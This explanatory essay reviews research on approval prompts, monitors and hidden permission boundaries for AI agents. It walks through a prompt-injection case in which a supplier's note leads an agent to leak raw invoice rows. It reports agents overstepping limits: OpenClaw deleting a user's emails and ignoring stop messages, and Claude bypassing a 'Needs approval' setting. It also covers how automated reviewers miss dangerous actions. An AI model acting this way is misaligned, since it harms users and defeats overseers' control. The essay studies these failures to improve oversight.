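Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested directly what an approval prompt should contain. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The work then goes wrong in three steps:

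1. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains a hidden instruction.
2. Following the note, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
3. It asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The user allows this tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. The manager would have the same problem if her assistant copied the customer list into a file called `prices.csv`.

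Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the request, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log, but quoted the instruction at the top and stated the combined effect just above the buttons. The statement read "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and explained that approving the request would send the attachment to the auditor. The reviewer could open the log entries behind this statement. The prompt did not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instruction.

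Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, twenty for each prompt. Each made twelve decisions about email, documents or purchasing, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
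| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Out of 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests, people using the last prompt approved 37 fewer unsafe ones than people using the first, but only seven fewer legitimate ones. They were evidently better at telling the two apart, and a little more suspicious. They also took twice as long and rated their workload higher, at an average of 43.0 compared with 27.3.

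Most of the improvement came from having more information. Showing people the log, the details and the original instruction accounts for 27 of the 37 unsafe approvals avoided, and organising the same facts accounts for the other ten. After adjusting for the task, its length and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising the facts cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the new layout may not have prevented any. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

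Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and do not report randomly assigning people to the prompts. The layout also made no difference in cases that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 requests with the log and seven of 30 with the consequence statement. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

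In the invoice example, an honest agent would also have to work from the raw rows to produce the totals the user wanted, so its file would be "built from" them too. The reviewer needs to know whether the agent copied the rows or added them up. By design, the monitor that produces these statements records everything that went into a file, in case something sensitive has come through. A statement that only listed those inputs would cause needless alarm about honest files, much as spreading trust labels do.

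### What the longer prompt costs

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than the manager would meet at work. Suppose ten requests in 10,000 were harmful, and people approved and refused at the same rates as in the study:

| | Short description | Combined consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 832 | 1,415 |
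| Total review time | 45 hours | 92 hours |

Once real reviewers learned how rare harmful requests were, they would probably refuse fewer legitimate ones but also miss more harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. The longer prompt therefore seems best suited to a few serious actions. An extra seventeen seconds is reasonable before a file leaves the firm, but too long for every calendar entry.

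The participants also had the advantage that the statements they saw were correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, without people, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. With parts of the record missing, it detected only 64% of the violations that took several steps to recognise. When the monitor misses a violation, the lack of a warning could falsely reassure the reviewer, as alerts seem to have done in Li and colleagues' experiment.

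Restating the user's own instruction seems to help software monitors as well as people. When the researchers removed the comparison with that instruction, the monitor's detection of such violations fell from 86% to 38%, and its false alerts rose from five to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A general warning that a file is sensitive is a poor substitute for this user's specific instruction, "totals only".

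The monitor also helped without a reviewer. When it blocked anything it classified as a violation or could not classify, successful attacks fell from 52 to six out of 120 against one agent, and from 58 to seven against another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest having code decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to people, with the missing evidence pointed out. They have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong consequence statement.

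### Faster checking and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. In one task, people used the agent to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

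The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand to replace the agent's long log. A flowchart showed the steps the agent had taken. A short text linked each claim to a screenshot. A checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed, for instance that the family did not want guest tickets. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed, so these figures are not directly comparable. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart helped least.

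For the last study, the researchers connected the checklist to the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
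| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the new interface, people caught mistakes faster but did not catch more of them. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy rose slightly only because they stopped rejecting right ones. The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary log, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful sign of a mistake. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

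These results are all tentative because the study had so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes no effect, and the one for the increase in false confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new interface's benefits.

Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence matched accuracy slightly better with their new layout than with the log. The source of the information may explain the difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their checklist on the agent's own reasoning and didn't correct its errors, so participants saw a green tick when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Hossain and colleagues took their statements from an independent record of events. A neat layout would make information from either source more convincing, even if it was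 false. However, one task involved checking facts on the web and the other involved comparing actions with instructions, and no study has yet varied only the source.

Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, which would also work well for the manager's email. She could read "Assumed that the client wants this year's prices" in a second and correct it without knowing how the assistant works. But the list would have to include assumptions the agent hadn't noticed it was making, which it would struggle to write down.

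### Comparisons without people

Testing many designs on people is slow, so some researchers have used simulated users instead. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs for managing an agent's permissions in three scenarios. Three kinds of simulated user answered all of the agent's questions.

No design did best everywhere. Brigham and colleagues conclude that user input can greatly strengthen privacy and security, that help from AI can reduce the mental effort of deciding, and that designers have to allow for permission fatigue. In their example, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. One of the six designs turned a single decision into a broader rule, which Yan notes could fail to fit a later case.

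Simulated users can show how a design performs if people answer in a certain way, including if they become careless, but not how people will actually answer. A simulated user feels no mental effort and acts tired only if a researcher makes it, so the conclusions about fatigue and effort need testing on people.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether organising the evidence of an agent's work helps AI monitors find decisions that the agent made by itself and that its user ought to check. Ordinary code grouped related actions and results, and linked each to the original record. This usually helped the eight language models tested as monitors find the important decisions and the evidence for them. Such a monitor could point out what the person overseeing the agent should look at, but the main experiments did not measure whether people then made better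 decisions.

### What researchers have tested on people overseeing agents

Some of these features have been through experiments with people and agents, while others rest on experience with browsers, phones and operating systems:

| Feature | Evidence from people overseeing agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exact details, original instruction and history | Fewer unsafe approvals, in one study of 80 people | Encryption users did better when the screen named the recipient, among other changes |
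| Statement of the combined consequence | Possibly fewer unsafe approvals than a log, and faster decisions | None directly comparable |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | Possibly faster checking, but no more errors caught and more false confidence | None directly comparable |
| Alerts that interrupt | More people noticed attacks than with a single notice at the start | Strong evidence from browsers |
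| Description from a trusted path | Not tested separately | A long-standing design principle in operating systems |
| Marked windows or documents | None | Widely used in Office and Qubes, with little evidence on understanding |
| Permission by picking a file | None | Established on phones and computers |
| Warnings that change appearance | None | Better decisions in the three-week phone experiment |
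| Masking or redacting untrusted text | None, only tests of the agents | None directly comparable |

Exact details and consequence statements are the prompt features with the most promising results, but both depend on the prompt being accurate, which nobody has tested as a separate feature. The details must match the action that will run, and the history behind the consequence statement must be true. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers could assume both because the researchers had prepared the scenarios. In a working product, the manager would need code that keeps its own record of what the assistant does and a part of the screen that the assistant cannot write on.

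## Do hidden boundaries weaken oversight, or can overseers do without understanding them?

Even if a prompt is accurate and appears on a part of the screen that the assistant cannot write on, it shows the sales manager only the requests that reach her. She may not know which requests the software has already decided, or by what rule. Some researchers think she cannot oversee the assistant properly without knowing this. Others think the software should protect her whether or not she understands how.

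### The argument from opacity

The case against hidden boundaries runs like this:

1. An overseer can prevent harm only if she knows enough about what the agent is doing and can change it.
2. A hidden boundary keeps some of that knowledge from her.
3. Without it, she will check the wrong things, approve requests she should refuse, or rely on a limit that does not exist.
4. Hidden boundaries therefore weaken oversight.

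Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, defend something close to the opening premise. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and work out what a person would need in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | The sales manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | "Don't send" actually stops the email |
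| Epistemic access | She knows enough about her situation, including what would reduce the risk | She knows that the attachment is the customer list |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and follow it through | She is not too tired or distracted to read the prompt |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests their due | She cares about her customers' privacy as well as a clear inbox |

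What Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, don't give an overseer causal power. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job. The conditions come from philosophical analysis and earlier research, not a new experiment, so they set a standard but don't show how many people meet it.

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer can be ignorant of a good deal as long as she knows enough to do her job. This is a problem for the argument from opacity, because a hidden boundary may not hide anything she needs to know. She can refuse to send the customer list without knowing that a quarantined model read the emails. But to judge whether a stranger could have put the word "urgent" in her summary, she has to know something about the quarantine.

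Bad oversight also has causes unrelated to hidden boundaries. People reasonably turn their attention elsewhere when a system works well, and if nothing goes wrong for a while, they can slip into what psychologists call learned carelessness. Sterz and colleagues also warn against giving one person two conflicting jobs, such as a recruiter who has to find the best candidates and also check the software for unfairness. The manager is in a similar position, since she wants her email answered and is also expected to stop the assistant from answering it wrongly.

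### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The rule would probably cover an agent that sorted job applications, but almost certainly not the manager's email assistant.

To the extent circumstances require, an overseer must be able to do five things: understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Sterz and colleagues point out that these cover causal power, knowledge and self-control fairly well but hardly address intentions. They find the list uneven because it puts a stop button alongside a vague requirement for understanding.

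They also note that the list leaves out the system's input, which can matter as much as its output. This is a serious gap for an agent, because nothing on the list expressly requires that an overseer be able to find out who wrote the text the agent has been reading.

The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Until courts or standards bodies decide what "effectively" means, nobody can say whether a hidden boundary would break the rule.

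### Pilots who lost track of the mode

Aviation supplies the best-known evidence that skilled people make mistakes when they don't know what state their automation is in. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods described how airline pilots lose track of modes, the settings that determine what an aircraft's automation does with a given command. An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. Entering "33" on its controls commanded a gentle descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode and a far steeper descent of 3,300 feet a minute in another. French investigators thought a mix-up of this kind was among the most likely explanations for the crash.

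Cockpit automation can also change modes without a new command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. A pilot who misses the change will keep taking actions that suit the old mode. This supports the premise that missing knowledge leads people to check the wrong things.

Making a boundary visible, the obvious remedy, may do little for an overseer who is looking somewhere else. Cockpits displayed the active mode all along, and the pilots still missed it, much as bank customers missed the absent padlock.

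Agents have modes too. In Claude Code's Manual mode, half an hour without a prompt suggests that the agent has not tried anything that needs permission. In auto mode, it may mean only that the automatic reviewer has not objected. A developer who has forgotten which mode she is in could misread the lack of prompts. Pilots train for a particular aircraft and fly with a colleague who can catch their mistakes. The manager has neither advantage, and her assistant may work differently after an update.

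### The deleted inbox

The safety researcher whose agent ignored "confirm before acting" was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent she was running on a computer at home, deleted a large number of her emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long context to make room for more. By her account, compaction removed the instruction, and the agent started deleting.

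Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which a user ordered her AI agent to stop. Her messages had no effect, and she had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

Nobody seems to have independently investigated the cause. Yue said she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. Still, this is the clearest public case of someone relying on a limit that did not exist.

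No attacker was involved, and Yue was not a novice. She presumably knew that language models sometimes fail to follow instructions, but she told a commenter that weeks of success had made her overconfident. She also needed to know, at the moment of compaction, that her limit was gone, and nothing on her screen seems to have shown it. She lacked causal power too, because the stop messages she sent from her phone did not work.

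The incident equally supports the view that overseers can do without understanding the boundaries. If program code had blocked every deletion until she clicked a button, she would have kept her emails even if she had never heard of compaction. According to a May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's documentation, commands run on the user's computer without approval prompts by default, which it describes as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant. Users can turn prompts on. The copy dates from after the incident, and the agent may have deleted the emails without running commands on her computer, so the documentation doesn't establish whether approval prompts would have saved them.

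Afterwards, the agent apologised and reported that it had written another instructed limit into its memory, a hard rule to get explicit approval before acting.

### When "Needs approval" did not mean approval

Michael and Roesner looked for differences between how agents' settings appear to work and what the agents do. In Claude's chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval". Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log listed the request as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They concluded that a language model was sometimes reviewing requests in the user's place without telling the user. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not require Claude to ask every time.

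In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had it when reopened. To remove it for good, a user had to use operating system features, where these existed, or uninstall the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, using its remote browser, opened Gmail without the permission that ordinary chat would have required.

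The harm in these examples is small. An unsent draft can't leak anything to an outsider, and creating it was at least related to what the researchers had asked for. The researchers could not inspect the code, so they inferred the hidden reviewer from the system's behaviour. But a label that misdescribes a boundary is worse than no label, because seeing "Needs approval" gives a manager a reason to relax when they might otherwise have stayed careful.

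Michael and Roesner warn that these products change rapidly, but no audit since June 2026 appears to have checked whether Anthropic has changed either behaviour. The first problem is avoidable, since OpenAI's Codex had a separate setting for automatic review, which was off by default. But users could not turn it on for some tools and leave it off for others.

### Protection that nobody has to understand

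The opposing view starts from the fact that encryption protects people's bank websites and WhatsApp messages even though hardly anyone understands it. On this view, users can get any decision wrong, so good engineers leave them as few as possible. Code doesn't get tired, people can't become habituated to a prompt that never appears, and an attacker can't talk them into lifting a restriction they have no power to lift.

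Explanation has a poor record. Google's redesigned browser warnings protected many more people without teaching them much, and pilots overlooked modes they had trained to recognise. If the aim is to keep the customer list inside the firm, and a few lines of code could do that, it seems perverse to spend effort explaining trust labels to the manager.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, offers the best technical support for this view. An ordinary cautious agent has to ask before every action with consequences, because it cannot tell which ones are safe. An agent with trust labels needs to ask only when an action fails the policy. Kolluri and colleagues built a system called Prudentia on top of FIDES that also gives the model the labels and policies, so that it can plan around them. They then counted how many approvals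 each agent needed on the tasks it completed in the AgentDojo benchmark, using one of OpenAI's older models:

| Agent | Approvals needed across the benchmark | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with trust labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With a different model, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks. On a second benchmark, where agents had to comment on or upvote posts, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Those tasks suited the design well because the agent never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

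Prudentia reduces the number of approvals partly by asking users a different question. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the agent can ask the user to endorse the email once and then carry out all ten without interrupting her. This is much more convenient than ten approvals, but if a stranger had added an eleventh item, the same click would approve that too. Kolluri and colleagues show how to ask people fewer questions, but they assumed that people would catch every harmful request and did not test how well anyone answers the questions that remain.

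### Letting a model approve

Program code can apply a policy only if somebody has written one that fits. Companies have begun to use a second language model to review actions that no written policy covers. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode allows the agent to read files and edit the current project without review, since the user can undo bad edits. Most other actions go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons more carefully before deciding.

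The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the actions themselves. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer round, and removes what the agent has read so that hidden instructions in it cannot reach the reviewer directly. It published these error rates:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
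| Real actions that went too far but got through, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data that got through, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, the reviewer would at these rates let through one or two harmful requests and block about 40 harmless ones, without taking up anyone's time. People using the best of Hossain and colleagues' prompts would let through slightly more harmful requests, refuse over a thousand legitimate ones and spend 92 hours. The requests in the two tests were very different, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but defenders of human approval still have to explain what benefit the 92 hours would bring.

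Anthropic makes a narrower claim. It calls auto mode a big improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on critical infrastructure. People had already caught some of the 52 actions, which came partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. The reviewer is also not a fully enforced limit, because code can ensure that every risky action goes to the reviewer, but not that the reviewer's answer is right.

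The reasons for the reviewer's mistakes matter more here than their rate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed its benefits.

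Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what information they would let an assistant share in imagined situations involving health, money, entertainment and other subjects. They combined a language model, which used each person's earlier answers, with a method that draws on the choices of similar people. The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% without any of the person's earlier answers, and answers from one to four earlier requests added 10.8%. When the system answered only if it was confident, accuracy reached 94.4%, but it left the other decisions open.

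An error rate of 15% would be too high for sending files to strangers, though it might be acceptable for choosing which questions to ask. Accuracy here also means agreement with what the person said, and participants often granted too much or too little access. A system that learned the manager's habits would learn her careless approvals as well as her careful ones. Knowing a person's preferences about sharing data also doesn't show whether an attacker wrote the request.

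### Why Wang and colleagues want people to stay involved

Wang and colleagues argue that agents cannot be made secure without human participation, and give five reasons.

Users' requests are too imprecise to judge an agent's actions by. Someone who asks an agent to read a file "and follow its instructions" has authorised any instructions an attacker put there. Anthropic's reviewer has the same difficulty when it must determine what "clean up" covers.

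The strongest of the five reasons is that some ambiguity remains however good the model is, because the missing information exists only in the user's head. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved success on programming tasks by up to 74%.

A model that reviews another model's actions can itself be attacked. Anthropic avoids much of this risk by hiding untrusted text from the reviewer. But if the agent then proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up.

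People state their intentions more reliably than models infer them. A rule that allows reading only within one project folder leaves nothing to interpret, whereas a model asked whether another file is "relevant" has to guess. This advantage applies to people who write such rules, but in Yan's experiment most people chose "ask" and left the decision open.

Finally, Wang and colleagues cite industry practice. All 21 products they surveyed in April 2026 kept people involved, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This argument is weaker now because auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, lets a model decide on individual actions by comparing them with what the user asked for. It returns to the user only after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in total. Even in April, the survey could show only that companies used approval prompts, which they might do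 because prompts work or because prompts shift responsibility to the customer.

Wang and colleagues criticize current products because users who click "always allow" keep widening what an agent may do, and few products help them narrow it again. Some object that human review can't keep up. Wang and colleagues reply that browser designers faced the same complaint about warnings and responded by improving them. But that history also supports the objection, because the improved warnings did little to help users understand.

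They have a better point about invisible safeguards. If an invisible check blocks something legitimate, the user cannot tell what happened or how to correct it, and has no basis for deciding how much to rely on the check. Even a 0.4% rate of such blocks matters when the blocked action is one the manager's client is waiting for.

### Which decisions cannot be settled in advance?

Both sides accept that code should enforce whatever rules people can write down. They disagree about how much is left over. The manager's morning contains some of each:

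| Decision | Can a rule settle it beforehand? | What she has to know at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May an outsider's email trigger a tool directly? | Yes, never | Nothing |
| May the customer list leave the firm? | Yes, never | Nothing, unless she needs an exception |
| May a client have the price list? | Yes, if she has written a rule for existing clients | Nothing, if the rule fits |
| Is the client's new email address really his? | No, the answer lies outside the system | Where the address came from, and how to check it |
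| May a partner see next year's discounts? | Only if she has foreseen the question | Exactly what would go, to whom, and why |
| Is the packaging offer worth a phone call? | No, she acts on it herself | Who wrote it |

It is especially hard to decide in advance when an agent may release private information. Kolluri and colleagues let users mark a whole email as trusted, but deliberately gave them no similar way to mark secret data as safe to share. Whether sharing is appropriate depends so much on the situation that they prefer to ask the user about each action. They also concede that labels protect against attackers but not against an agent's own mistakes, so an action can satisfy every security policy and still be wrong.

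Other decisions could be settled early but usually aren't. The manager could write a rule about price lists today, but probably won't think of it until a client asks. Wang and colleagues suggest having the software look for ambiguities before the agent starts work, when the user is already thinking about the task. That would leave fewer decisions for later, but some would remain, since the client's new address may arrive halfway through.

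Hidden boundaries therefore weaken oversight in some cases but not all. If code keeps the customer list inside the firm without ever needing a decision from the manager, she loses nothing by not knowing how it works. But when the software passes a decision to her, she needs to know where the request came from, what will happen if she agrees, and what nobody has checked. If she wrongly believes that the quarantine has verified the client's address, she will approve the change, and reading the prompt more closely would not help her.

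Even largely automatic protection still needs this kind of explanation. Kolluri and colleagues suggest using their labels to show people where data came from when the system asks for approval, but they leave the design of those prompts to future work. Automatic protection removes the easy questions, so the manager would get fewer prompts, but a larger share of them would depend on facts that only she could judge.

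### Who takes the blame?

Suppose the assistant asks "Send the client the file he asked for?", the manager clicks "Send", and the customer list goes out. The log will show that she approved it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish described how people in this position get blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the responsibility for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

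Sterz and colleagues count people as morally responsible only if they had causal power, self-control and sufficient knowledge. The manager did not know which file she was sending, so blaming her would be a mistake by this standard. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating it as a legal test, and a court might well reach a different conclusion.

Overseers seem to judge themselves in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in which a drone crashed, found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. This doesn't show how their employers or the public would have seen it.

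Blame can also disappear altogether. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports remarks that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, made after the inbox was deleted. She described "accountability laundering", in which a company responds to a failure by saying that the algorithm did it, and demanded an audit of the whole chain of events. Nobody had to shift the blame from Yue, because she took it herself and called the incident a "rookie mistake". Crawford concluded instead that an agent that defeats a safety director needs much more testing before other people rely on it.

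Overseers are sometimes partly to blame, as the manager would be if the prompt had named the customer list and she had clicked without reading it. Expecting to answer for a decision can also make people more attentive, though Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who has to file a report whenever she overrules the software may stop overruling it. How much blame the manager deserves depends on what she could have known when she clicked. To establish that, an investigator would need a log of her approval, the exact prompt she saw, the material the assistant had read before it wrote the request, and any related actions the software had already allowed without asking her.
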